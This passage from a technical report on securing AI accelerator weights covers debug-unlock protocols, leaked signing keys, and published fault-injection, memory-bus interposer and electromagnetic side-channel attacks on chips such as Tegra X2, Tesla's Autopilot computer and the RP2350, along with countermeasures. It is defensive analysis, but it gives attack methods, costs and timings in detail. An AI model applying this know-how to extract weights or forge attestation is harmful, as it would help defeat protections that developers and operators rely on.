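For example, suppose a chip has four permissions. An engineer requests the first three (R = 1110), the certificates allow the last three (C = 0111), and the chip takes the second out of the engineer's control (M = 1011). With V = 0000, the result is 0010, so the engineer receives only the third permission. If the chip maker set V to 0100 by mistake, the engineer would also receive the second permission, even if no certificate authorised it.

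Requesting more permissions than are allowed doesn't make ADAC authentication fail. Trusted Firmware's *PSA ADAC Scenarios*, a list of tests for the protocol, includes a case in which a mask denies a permission and authentication must still succeed. The engineer should therefore check which permissions took effect. In Caliptra, by contrast, a reply signed with the keys for the wrong debug level doesn't unlock anything.

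Certificates can also restrict access to one life-cycle state, one family of chips or one particular chip. A repair company could therefore receive a certificate that unlocks only the accelerator it is repairing and grants only the permissions it needs.

| | Caliptra 2.1 | ADAC 1.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 48 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Algorithms | ECC and ML-DSA together | A choice of conventional algorithms |
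| Size of reply | 7,500 bytes | About 540 bytes with two certificates and ECDSA P-256 |
| Chip identifier in the signed reply | Always | Optional |
| Who can approve access | Holders of the keys for that level | Anyone with a suitable certificate |
| Root of trust's secrets | Cleared first | Designer's choice |

ADAC's replies are smaller partly because it lacks quantum-resistant signatures, a drawback for a chip that must rely on the same fused key for years. Arm also leaves encryption of the debug connection outside the protocol, so someone who taps the cable after a successful unlock may be able to read whatever the engineer reads.

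Arm says a cold reset should lock a production chip again, but it lets permissions survive a warm reset so that engineers can debug the start-up process. An operator who receives an accelerator back from repair should therefore cut its power completely before loading any weights. ADAC extends beyond microcontrollers such as STMicroelectronics'. The change log of Trusted Firmware's *Authenticated Debug Access Control component* records the addition of a platform based on Neoverse, Arm's line of server processors.

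### Keeping the signing key safe

Anyone who obtains the private keys can sign unlocks that the chip accepts. Debug keys have already leaked from computer makers. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* traces the best-known case to a March 2023 attack on the computer maker MSI. The ransomware group Money Message demanded $4 million and began publishing the stolen data after saying that MSI had refused to pay. The leak included keys for Boot Guard, Intel's check on start-up firmware. According to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, the security firm Binarly found firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for 116 products in the leaked source code.

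The leak also included a private debug key. Binarly (2023) linked it to an Intel feature called Orange Unlock and concluded from Intel's documentation that it appeared more powerful than the Boot Guard keys. Binarly found the same key in source code from ASUS and detected it on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. A theft from one company therefore exposed a key that affected several others.

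According to Decipher's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*, Intel said that each system manufacturer generates its own Boot Guard keys and that the leaked keys were not Intel's. But Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* reports that several manufacturers had used the same Boot Guard keys, which shouldn't happen if each generates its own. Binarly also describes a now-deleted GitHub repository that contained private keys for unlocking debugging on devices with Intel's Apollo Lake processors.

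These cases involved ordinary computers and are evidence of exposed keys, not of stolen models. The MSI debug key was an ordinary file among the source code, so whoever copied the code also got the key. An accelerator maker could easily make the same mistake.

A hardware security module, the tamper-resistant computer that makers also use to sign chip certificates, prevents this kind of copying because it signs without releasing the private key. An intruder who takes over the connected software may still request signatures until the maker cuts off access, but can't stockpile them because each new unlock needs a signature over a new nonce. Arm also recommends using intermediate certificates for everyday work, so that the maker can keep the most sensitive key on an offline machine.

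Requiring several approvers protects against a single dishonest or careless employee. Suppose the module signs only when three of five people agree, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of deceiving or bribing each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker gets three approvals about once in 860 attempts, compared with once in 20 for a single approver. But a convincing false repair request could deceive all five, so the approvers should check different facts.

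Because Caliptra uses a pair of signatures, a maker could also divide control by keeping the ECC key in one module and the ML-DSA key in another, under separate teams or companies. Neither holder could then unlock a chip alone, at least until a quantum computer could break ECC.

Approvers also need to know which chip they are unlocking. Caliptra's challenge contains an identifier but no signature from the chip, so it doesn't prove which chip produced it. A thief with access to a working accelerator could submit its challenge and claim the accelerator is faulty. The signer should compare the identifier with a repair record and confirm with the operator that the machine is out of service.

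The signing service should log the chip, the level, the approvers and the reason for each request. If the private keys never leave the service, this log will include every signed unlock, because each one needs a new signature. Delegation makes the log incomplete. Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock* describes an access certificate that lets another company create any number of unlock tokens without returning to the issuer. This helps a busy repair centre, but the issuer has to rely on the other company's records.

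In some designs, a token can also remain valid after the repair. Silicon Labs' *Debug Lock and Unlock Process* describes a chip that stores its nonce in flash memory and compares it with the one in the token. After the session, the engineer should make the chip generate a new nonce, because otherwise the old token presumably still works.

An expiry date would limit such mistakes, but a chip can enforce one only if it has a clock that the attacker can't set back. ADAC's standard certificate fields include no expiry date. A maker that delegates access can instead limit each certificate to one chip, or keep the last private key in its own service and stop signing when the repair ends.

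A leaked debug key is harder to replace than a leaked firmware key. Caliptra's boot ROM checks whether the maker has revoked a firmware key, but CHIPS Alliance lists no such check for debug keys. The maker seals the debug keys' hashes into the chip at the factory, so a leaked key pair could remain valid for the life of every chip that trusts it. Using different debug keys for each production batch would limit the damage to one batch, but the maker would have more keys to protect.

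## How debug locks have been broken

An attacker can open a correctly locked debug port by disturbing the chip while it checks the lock, a technique called fault injection. A chip computes reliably only within its rated range of voltage, clock speed and temperature. Outside that range, a processor may miscalculate, fail to store a value or skip an instruction. If it skips the instruction that refuses access, it continues as if it had granted access.

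The cheapest method is to briefly change the chip's supply voltage. Electromagnetic pulses and lasers can target a smaller part of the chip but need more sophisticated equipment. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) notes that smartcard makers were hardening their chips against such attacks around 2000, but that makers of larger chips often still don't harden theirs.

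An attack can fail most of the time and still be practical, because a machine can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attacker makes r attempts per second, the average time to a success is

T = 1/(pr).

An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt takes half a second on average at 200 attempts a second. At three attempts a second, an attack with a 10 per cent chance takes about 3.3 seconds.

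### A factory test program that ran again

Bittner and colleagues attacked the Tegra X2, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2016 for gaming and machine learning. Tesla has used it for driver assistance and Mercedes-Benz for its infotainment system. The chip's boot ROM contains a program that Nvidia uses for testing, which accepts code over a serial cable and runs it with the highest privileges, without checking a signature. On chips that Nvidia sells, fuse settings make the boot ROM skip this program.

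The researchers had physical access to a development module and modified its circuit board. They disturbed the supply voltage while the boot ROM was acting on the fuses, and the test program ran. They describe their equipment as cheap and readily available but give no total price. The first success took about eight hours of automated attempts. After that, they could repeat the attack in under ten seconds, usually under two.

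Bittner and colleagues obtained the whole boot ROM and the keys that decrypt the next stage of start-up code. The boot ROM normally blocks access to the fused keys once it has loaded them, but the test program ran before that step, so the keys were still readable. They did not try to copy a neural network, but an attacker who controls the first stage of start-up can replace everything that loads after it. Because the attack takes only seconds, a small device hidden on the board could repeat it at every start.

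Nvidia reproduced the attack and confirmed that it affected this chip and earlier ones. The company said all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For chips already in use, it suggested covering the sensitive parts of the board with tough epoxy or fixed metal shielding, and building components into the board to smooth out voltage changes. An attacker who wants to break into only one chip can avoid all of these protections by moving it to a custom board.

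Nvidia already knew how to harden boot code. Leaked source code for the X1+, a revised version of the X2's predecessor, contained most of the software defences that Bittner and colleagues recommend, but the X2 had none of them.

### The key to Tesla's model weights

In 2023, three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin used a voltage attack to gain root access (full administrative control) on Tesla's Autopilot computer. According to the abstract of their Chaos Computer Club talk, they could extract arbitrary code and user data, along with a key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. They also recovered a video with GPS coordinates that the car's previous owner had deleted, according to SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'*.

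The attack requires the circuit board, and the researchers used one from a scrapped car. Aussiedlerbote's *Chaos Computer Club Congress*, citing Der Spiegel, puts the cost of their tools at about 600 euros. *Berlin researchers hack Tesla's autopilot*, also from Aussiedlerbote, says the method is impractical outside a laboratory, so a thief could hardly use it on someone else's parked car. But a competitor who wants the software can buy a car or just the board.

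The abstract mentions Autopilot's machine-learning models as something the hardware protects, but does not claim that the researchers took them. *Glitching AP4*, a later slide deck by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes how Hardware 4, the next version of the computer, handles the model weights. Tesla's servers send the car encrypted weights and, separately, an encrypted copy of the key that decrypts them. One processor on the chip decrypts this weight key, and another re-encrypts it with a key held in the chip's hardware and saves it. To run the model, the computer decrypts the weights into memory reserved for the neural processor, and they never leave that memory unencrypted.

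The weight key has weaker protection. It is briefly unencrypted in the first processor's ordinary memory, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the things an attacker can extract. Someone with the key and the encrypted file could decrypt the weights on any computer, without accessing the neural processor's memory. In their slides, the team members warn that the attack threatens Tesla's weights in particular, but they do not report decrypting any.

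Cars with the same hardware and software presumably run the same model, so a thief would need to break into only one of them. Encrypting the weights with a different key for each car would not prevent this, because every key would decrypt the same weights.

The chip's root key and the one that protects saved data, two other keys, seemed to be safe. They stay in hardware key slots, which let the encryption circuit use a key without letting software read it. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend using such slots wherever possible. An attacker who controls the chip may still be able to make it decrypt data, but can't copy the key to use elsewhere.

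The researchers succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts on the one Hardware 4 chip they measured, or about once in 206. At 33 attempts a second, that is about one success every six seconds. They had to remove more components than on the previous version but found no new defences. The researchers had shared their 2023 findings with Tesla, but Hardware 4 came out that same year, so Tesla had probably finished the design before it could respond.

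Tesla's infotainment computer, which uses an AMD processor, had a similar weakness. Thinkst's *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* summarises a talk on a voltage attack against that processor's root of trust. The speakers used low-cost equipment to extract a key unique to the vehicle, and they described the flaw as unpatchable.

### A debug lock opened by laser

The RP2350, Raspberry Pi's chip with eight copies of its debug flag, is a microcontroller, not an AI accelerator, but it is useful evidence because its maker documents its defences and pays people to attack them. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists a glitch detector, a coprocessor that double-checks critical steps, and boot code hardened against faults.

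Raspberry Pi's first public challenge to hack its RP2350 chip ran from August to December 2024 and had four winners. The hardened boot code was designed for the chip's Arm cores, but the chip also has RISC-V cores. Aedan Cullen used a voltage attack to turn on the RISC-V cores, which the fuses had "permanently disabled", along with their debug port, and read the secret (Tom's Hardware, *It looks like the Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge has been beaten*). *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025) describes a separate attack that bypassed secure boot with a laser system courk had built. Raspberry Pi then released a revised chip, the A4, with stronger boot code and changes to its fuse memory.

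Plin attacked a single A4 chip. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (September 2026), by Ledger Donjon, the security team of the wallet maker Ledger, puts the cost of the laboratory equipment at about $250,000. The attacker must have the chip and cut into its package, which causes permanent damage. To find where to aim the laser, Plin first spent about 55 hours photographing the faint light that working transistors emit. After calibration, the laser restored secure debug access in as little as five seconds.

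The glitch detector was at its most sensitive setting but did not prevent the attack. It detects disturbances in the clock or power supply, whereas a laser directly affects a tiny area of the chip. The chip also has lock bits that stop software from changing the debug settings, but the laser changed them even with the locks on. It often set the locks as well, so software could no longer close the port until the chip restarted.

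Plin used this access to read a 128-bit test secret, but only in a recovery mode that does not run the chip's usual start-up firmware. During a normal start-up, that firmware blocked all access to the secret, and reopening debugging did not remove the block. The stored policy allowed secure software to read the secret and relied on the firmware to close access at each start-up, so the secret stayed readable in recovery mode.

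Plin reported the attack to Raspberry Pi on 28 July 2026. Firmware can't fully fix the problem because an attacker can stop the processor before the firmware reacts, or use the recovery mode. A complete fix would probably require another revision of the chip.

### Why a protected setting is not enough

In all three cases, the fuses kept their correct values. The Tegra X2's boot ROM read the right fuses but took the wrong branch. Tesla's chip accepted start-up code that the researchers had signed, even though their certificate's hash did not match the one it should have trusted. On the RP2350, the eight copies of the flag were still set to disable debugging, but a single register could override them.

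The chips protected the stored policy well, but not the circuit or code that enforced it. Extra copies of a flag don't help if the attacker can change the result after the chip has read them. Plin concludes that redundancy should extend from the fuses to the register that opens the port.

A chip with a security certificate can still be vulnerable. The Hacker News' *Laser Attack Resets Tangem Wallet Passwords on Cards That Can't Be Patched* (2026) describes another attack by Ledger Donjon, on Tangem's cryptocurrency card, whose chip is certified to a high grade, EAL6+. The card's password-reset feature relied on one check, and a laser pulse during that check let the researchers set a new password. The attack worked on every card they tried. Tangem can't fix the cards it has sold because it designed them not to accept updates.

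| Target | Equipment | Time per chip after preparation | Can the maker fix chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegra X2 | Cheap, no total given | Seconds | No, but board shielding makes the attack harder |
| Tesla Autopilot | About €600 | About six seconds (Hardware 4) | No fix reported |
| Tangem card | About $250,000 | About two hours | No |
| RP2350 | About $250,000 | Five seconds at best | Only partly, with firmware |

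On RAND's scale, €600 is within an amateur's $1,000 budget, although the Tesla attack required expert knowledge. A $250,000 laboratory is within a crime syndicate's $1 million budget. An attacker can reuse the equipment, so each further chip costs much less.

Tangem replied that a thief can't tell whether a stolen card holds $50 or $50 million, which makes such an expensive attack a poor gamble. It also pointed out that Ledger is a competitor. The cost argument is weaker for AI hardware, because a thief usually knows which model a car or server runs and can estimate its value.

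### Countermeasures and their costs

Designers can repeat a check, so that one fault is no longer enough, or wait a random time before it, so that the attacker doesn't know when to strike. Suppose that a chip is as easy to disturb as Tesla's Hardware 4, that faults are independent, and that a delay can place a check at any of 1,000 equally likely moments. The average times would be:

| Design | Attempts per success | Average time at 33 attempts a second |
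|---|---|---|
| One check | 206 | 6 seconds |
| Two checks | 42,000 | 21 minutes |
| One check after a random delay | 206,000 | 1.7 hours |
| Two checks, each after its own random delay | 42 billion | 40 years |

Checking twice adds little protection by itself, but combining it with the other method works well because their effects multiply. Together they slow start-up slightly and add some code to the boot ROM. The maker also has to inspect the compiled program, because compilers often delete the second check as redundant.

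Real attackers may do better than the table suggests. The Chaos Computer Club talk *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* describes an attack on the original RP2350 that used two faults to read secrets from its fuse memory. An attacker who can recognise the check from the chip's power consumption can also wait out the delay. Neither method protects a register that holds its value continuously. Plin had no time limit because the recovery mode kept the chip waiting.

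Such registers need redundant enforcement logic. The designer can store the permission in several separate registers, use bit patterns that differ in many places, and open the port only if all the registers agree. This takes extra testing and some extra circuitry, though little relative to the size of an accelerator. The copies should be far apart so that one laser pulse can't change them all. An error in any copy keeps the port closed, which may occasionally block a legitimate repair.

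Caliptra has some of this protection. CHIPS Alliance requires the hardware to control life-cycle changes without firmware and to include redundancy against faults. But the register that records an approved debug level uses only one bit per level, and Caliptra's periodic checks of its fuse data don't cover that register. Nobody has shown this to be a weakness in a real chip, but a designer should check whether changing that bit would open a port.

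**Voltage and clock monitors** can detect a disturbance and shut the chip down. Bittner and colleagues describe an Nvidia patent in which circuits on one power supply monitor the others, so that a disturbance on one supply doesn't also disable its monitor. They caution that some disturbances may still cause errors without triggering an alarm. False alarms are a particular concern on an accelerator because its voltage shifts as heavy workloads start and stop, and a monitor that is too sensitive could interrupt a job running on thousands of chips.

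CHIPS Alliance leaves glitch detectors to the chip's designer and lists configuring them as a task for the management processor's firmware. A detector that doesn't work until firmware configures it can't protect the code that runs earlier, and the Tegra X2 attack targeted the start of the boot process. The designer should therefore have the detectors working by default as soon as the chip has power.

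The last defence is **to have no secrets present when debugging could open**. Caliptra clears its secrets when someone requests debugging, and CHIPS Alliance requires it to clear them again when debugging is enabled. The second clearing matters because a fault might open a port without any request. The circuit that overwrites an accelerator's weights before the ports open should therefore respond to the opening signal as well as to a request, and it needs protection from faults too. Overwriting the weights loses evidence and forces the operator to reload the model, even after a false alarm.

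### What is unknown about data-centre accelerators

Little comparable work on current data-centre accelerators is public, so outsiders can't tell whether those chips' debug locks would resist these attacks. Nvidia's assurance to Bittner and colleagues covered newer Tegra chips, which it sells for cars and robots, but not its data-centre GPUs.

The lack of published attacks on data-centre accelerators may be due more to the cost of research than to better security. Bittner and colleagues used a development module that anyone could buy, register descriptions that Nvidia had published, and leaked source code from an earlier chip. Data-centre accelerators are far more expensive, and a researcher might ruin several before succeeding.

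A laser attack may be harder on an AI accelerator because the chip is much larger. An accelerator of eight square centimetres has almost 600 times the area of the RP2350's logic, which covers about 1.4 square millimetres. The accelerator's transistors are also much smaller, so one pulse would hit more of them. But an attacker who could locate the root of trust would have to search only a small part of the chip.

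Opening the package also cuts the power, which erases the weights from HBM, so the attacker would more likely look for secrets or keys stored in fuses. These could help a stolen chip pass as a genuine one and request the weights later.

Voltage attacks may not require opening the server. Bittner and colleagues note that many voltage regulators accept digital commands, and that software can send these commands on some computers. They cite attacks on Intel processors that worked this way. If an accelerator's regulator accepts similar commands from the host or the BMC, an administrator could try to cause a fault remotely. The maker can prevent this by locking safe voltage limits in hardware before any of the operator's software runs.

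Independent testing would answer some of these questions. Raspberry Pi's chief executive, Eben Upton, told Tom's Hardware (*Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced*) that the company wanted to find weaknesses before the chip was in wide use. An accelerator maker could likewise lend samples to several laboratories before its chips are in wide use. Buyers would then need to know which revision each laboratory tested, what equipment it used, how long the work took and which secrets it accessed.

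## Encrypting weights in memory, and reading them physically

An attacker who gets past the debug locks, or who probes the board directly, can read the memory. An accelerator can make that data useless to the attacker by storing the weights encrypted and decrypting them only as they return to the chip. The decrypted weights still pass through on-chip SRAM, so the ports that reach it have to stay closed.

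Unencrypted weights may take little skill to copy. *Tessera* describes a test on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia module whose processor and GPU share one memory. A program with ordinary administrator rights used the graphics driver to find where the weights of three small models were stored, mapped those addresses into its own memory and copied every byte, all without exploiting a flaw.

### Counter-mode encryption

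Most designs for encrypted accelerator memory use AES, a standard cipher that encrypts 16 bytes at a time with a secret key. Applying AES directly to the weights has two drawbacks. Identical blocks produce identical ciphertext, which reveals patterns, and the chip can't start decrypting a block until it arrives from memory.

In counter mode, the chip instead encrypts a number that it never uses twice. The result is 16 random-looking bytes, called the keystream. The chip combines the keystream with the data by XOR (written ⊕), which flips each data bit wherever the keystream has a 1. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, give the usual form as

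C = P ⊕ AES_K(address ‖ version),

where P is the plaintext, C the ciphertext, K the key and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. A second XOR with the same keystream restores P.

The chip knows the address as soon as it requests the data, so it can compute the keystream while it waits. On the three platforms measured for *Tessera*, a keystream took 4 to 17 nanoseconds and a memory access took 39 to 72. A cipher that had to wait for the data would add its delay to every access. On the Xavier, where the keystream took 16.8 nanoseconds and the memory access 43.2, that would cut throughput to 43.2/(43.2 + 16.8), or 72 per cent of the maximum, by *Tessera*'s simple model.

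The address and version number ensure that no keystream repeats. If two blocks shared a keystream S, then

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂,

and the encryption would cancel out. Neural networks make this mistake especially costly because they contain many zeros. A block of zeros encrypts to S itself, so an attacker who guesses that the most common ciphertext stands for zero can decrypt everything else that uses S. The address gives each location its own keystream, and the chip increases the version number each time it writes to that location.

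### Detecting changed and replayed data

Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. In counter mode, flipping one bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of plaintext, so an attacker who can write to memory could reverse a weight's sign without knowing the key. The chip can detect this with a message authentication code, a short value computed from a block of memory, its address and a second secret key. It stores the code when it writes the block, then recomputes the code and compares the two when it reads the block.

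An attacker could still save an old block along with its code and version number, and later put all three back. To detect this replay, the chip hashes the version numbers in groups, then hashes those hashes, and so on up to a single value that it stores internally. If an attacker restored an old version number, the recomputed value wouldn't match the stored one.

All this extra data uses memory bandwidth. An eight-byte code for every 64-byte block adds 12.5 per cent, or 17.5 gigabytes for a 140-gigabyte model, and seven-byte version numbers add another 15.3 gigabytes. At three terabytes per second, for example, reading the weights once takes 46.7 milliseconds without protection and 57.6 with it, not counting the hash tree. A language model reads its weights for every word fragment it generates, so a single user would wait about 23 per cent longer for each fragment.

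### Why unchanging weights cost less to protect

During inference, the chip writes the weights to memory once and then only reads them, so it can use one version number for the whole model and keep it in a register. If the chip chooses a new key or starting value for each load, an attacker has no older version to replay, and the chip does not need the stored version numbers or the hash tree.

The codes can also cover larger blocks. One eight-byte code per 512 bytes adds 1.6 per cent. With one code per layer, an 80-layer model would need only 640 bytes of codes, which fit easily on the chip.

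The chip can't check a layer's code until it has read the whole layer, so using one code per layer suits models that use every weight on each pass. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its blocks of weights, called experts, for each word fragment, so it would need a separate code for each expert.

The data a language model keeps about each conversation still needs version numbers because it changes constantly. But an accelerator works in a fixed order, so it can calculate many of those numbers instead of storing them. MGX, an earlier design that Xuan and colleagues use for comparison, does this.

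### What two 2026 designs claim

Xuan and colleagues simulated two accelerators, one modelled on Google's first TPU and the other on Samsung's Exynos 990 phone chip, running 13 neural networks. They compared their design with MGX and with a scheme based on SGX, Intel's protection for individual programs. The average results for the server chip were:

| Scheme | Extra memory traffic | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
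| SGX, 64-byte blocks | 30% | 22% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 12.5% | 11% |
| Xuan and colleagues, one code per layer | 0.12% | Negligible |

MGX's extra traffic matches what the codes alone would add, as expected for a design that stores no version numbers. The simulated server chip had 20 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, less than a hundredth of the three terabytes per second in the example above. The results are therefore better evidence for the principle than for any particular figure on a current accelerator.

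The design can also use a single code for the whole model, but the chip then detects tampering only at the end of a pass. A system that uses a single code should therefore hold back the model's answer until the check succeeds.

A chip maker should have cryptographers examine a second part of the design before using it. Xuan and colleagues use one AES circuit instead of several in parallel, and derive extra keystreams by XORing its output with different combinations of round keys, which AES computes from the main key. If two 16-byte pieces of a block are both zero, XORing their ciphertexts cancels the shared AES output and leaves only a combination of round keys. The researchers argue that round keys are secret and behave like random values, but this case would expose information about them.

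*Tessera* covers phone-class chips and projects that decryption would leave 98.4 per cent of the memory bandwidth available. Nobody has built the chip. The projection combines measured memory delays with the speed of AES in software, and its model leaves out effects such as competition for the memory. The model also leaves out authentication codes, so the figure accounts for encryption but not tamper detection. *Tessera* ranks this omission as the most important gap to close before production.

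A comparison in the same paper puts the penalty for page-level encryption at up to 32 times, assuming the engine must fetch a full 4,096-byte page to decrypt a 128-byte piece. An engine that decrypts smaller blocks, as processors' own memory encryption does, would avoid most of that penalty.

*Tessera*'s formula assigns one counter value to each 64-byte line, but a line needs four 16-byte keystream blocks. The design presumably varies the counter between blocks, since the throughput estimate allows for four AES operations. Otherwise, all four blocks would use the same keystream. The counter also depends on the physical address, which a developer who encrypts the model in advance can't know. The device would have to load the model at an agreed address, or count addresses from the model's first byte.

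*Tessera* estimates that its AES circuit would take up 0.04 square millimetres and use 90 milliwatts at 22.4 gigabytes per second. Scaled up to three terabytes per second for a larger chip, the circuitry would take up about five square millimetres, less than one per cent of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator, and use about 12 watts. Jain and colleagues call the overhead of encrypting HBM prohibitive, but this rough calculation suggests that the encryption circuits alone would be practical. It ignores wiring, added delay and tamper detection.

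### What Nvidia's accelerators encrypt

Current Nvidia data-centre GPUs encrypt data on their links but not in their memory. With confidential computing on, Hopper GPUs and their Blackwell successors encrypt data crossing PCIe. Nvidia also lists encryption of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, for Blackwell systems with up to eight GPUs. Jain and colleagues say Hopper also encrypts NVLink, which buyers of Hopper systems should confirm with Nvidia.

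Descriptions of HBM encryption can be misleading. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says in its introduction that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but its detailed list of what the hardware encrypts contains only PCIe copies, commands to the GPU and NVLink traffic. This agrees with Jain and colleagues, who say that both generations restrict access to HBM without encrypting it. A buyer of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, should ask whether PCIe, NVLink and HBM are each encrypted, because a promise to protect "data in use" doesn't establish that any of them is.

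Leaving HBM unencrypted helps limit the slowdown from encryption. The weights cross PCIe once, when the service starts. Asad and Grunseid measured about ten gigabytes per second for encrypted transfers to one GPU, because a single processor core does the encryption. At that rate, a 140-gigabyte model takes 14 seconds to load, and the GPU then reads the weights from HBM at full speed.

Nvidia claims that inference with confidential computing reaches "up to 98%" of unprotected performance. It tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on its B300 system, with four to 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, and by 3.9 per cent on average. Only two of the 14 settings reached 98 per cent of unprotected throughput.

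Asad and Grunseid's measurements are independent of Nvidia, though both work at Confidential.ai, a company that publishes software for confidential computing. They used one server with eight B200 GPUs and ran each workload with the protection on and off, changing nothing else:

| Workload | Performance lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
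| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Standard software loses so much performance because, with the protection on, it has to wait for each new word fragment to come back from the GPU before it can schedule the next step. Encryption also adds about 12 microseconds to each GPU command, and generating one word fragment can take nearly 200 commands. Recording the whole sequence once and starting it with a single command reduced the slowdown from 141 per cent to 4 per cent in a synthetic test. Combined with changes to the serving software, this brought the loss on one GPU below 1 per cent. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange so much data over NVLink.

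Jain and colleagues gave a delay of 10 to 20 per cent as a reason operators leave confidential computing off. Asad and Grunseid's newer measurements weaken that reason for operators who can configure their software well. The measurements don't show that the protection works, because Asad and Grunseid assumed it was secure.

### Tapping the memory of server processors

The main processor is part of the protected system too, and its memory is much easier to reach than HBM. Ordinary memory modules plug into sockets, so an attacker can insert an interposer, a small circuit board that copies the signals between a module and its socket. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer for DDR5, the memory in current servers. They spent under $1,000 and used second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

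Intel's server processors encrypt this memory without a version number, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This does little harm to weights, which don't change, but it can seriously compromise a program that signs messages.

Programs often compute a signature by processing a secret number k a few bits at a time and looking up a table entry for each group of bits. If the program processes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. The attackers recorded each entry's ciphertext while the program filled the table. When the program later read an entry, they matched its ciphertext to their records and learned the corresponding bits of k.

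Knowing k is enough to calculate the private signing key. In the standard elliptic-curve scheme, the signature contains two numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + rd)/k,

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and the arithmetic is modulo a public number. Rearranging gives d = (sk − h)/r. A single signature was enough to extract an Intel attestation key, the key a processor uses to vouch for its own condition.

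The attackers also needed control of the operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for these protections, and the interposer could observe only one channel, so they modified the system to place the target's data on that channel. An amateur could afford the equipment, but someone with the required access is probably the operator, or a technician working with the operator's administrator. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

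Chuang and colleagues could use the stolen key to sign false statements about any machine. They also passed the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing while running GPU workloads without any protection, by presenting a genuine Nvidia statement from another computer. They did not need physical access to a GPU's memory. A developer relying on those checks could send the key that decrypts its weights to an unprotected server.

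They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but not from a probe on the memory bus.

Two related attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on the older DDR4 memory, according to Wombatech. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs only software, not a probe. The attack ran unauthorised code on the processor's security controller, then used flaws in the fuse controller's access rules to read the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key.

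### The makers' replies

SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel also considers them out of scope and told the researchers that it can't change the encryption hardware through an update. According to Wombatech, Nvidia also excludes physical attacks.

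The makers have a reasonable technical explanation. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers protected memory more strongly but supported only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the protection to support a terabyte. Much of the overhead of the stronger protection comes from the version numbers and hash tree described above.

The exclusion still leaves a gap for a developer who rents hardware, because confidential computing is meant to protect the weights from the operator, who has physical access. Some services now check that a processor is in a known secure facility, or accept only listed processors. These measures can keep secrets from reaching a machine in a hobbyist's home, but they require the developer to trust the data centre's guards and technicians again.

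Weights in HBM are harder to tap because there is no socket inside the package for an interposer. On-chip SRAM is even less exposed, but Lee and colleagues describe attacks on ordinary processors in which SRAM kept its contents because it had a separate power supply. They also describe data leaving a lasting imprint in SRAM cells. When they wrote, nobody had shown either on an AI accelerator, though they thought the methods might transfer.

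### Reading weights from electromagnetic radiation

Memory encryption doesn't hide the arithmetic a chip does with the decrypted weights. When a register changes value, the current it draws depends on how many bits change, and that current produces a weak electromagnetic signal. An attacker who knows the inputs can try different guesses for a weight, calculate how many bits would change for each input, and compare the predictions with recordings of the signal. The correct guess should match the recordings best.

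In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) first tried this with a probe placed directly over the exposed silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano's GPU. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network. Most weights took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, whereas an earlier attack needed millions. Part of this reduction came from modelling 32 parallel threads together, because a GPU multiplies the same weight by several inputs at once. In one example, combining three moments that depended on the same weight reduced the number of recordings to just over 10,000.

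The attackers had to choose the inputs. The GPU added four products before storing a result, so they set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight. They also had an oscilloscope taking 20 billion samples a second and unlimited access to the board.

They then tested a consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Using an antenna one metre away, behind glass, they could count the word fragments that the model generated. They could also detect some information about individual weights, but only by assuming that they already knew seven of the eight weights combined in each stored result.

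That left 5,106 possible values for the eighth weight. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the signal at this distance isn't practical yet.

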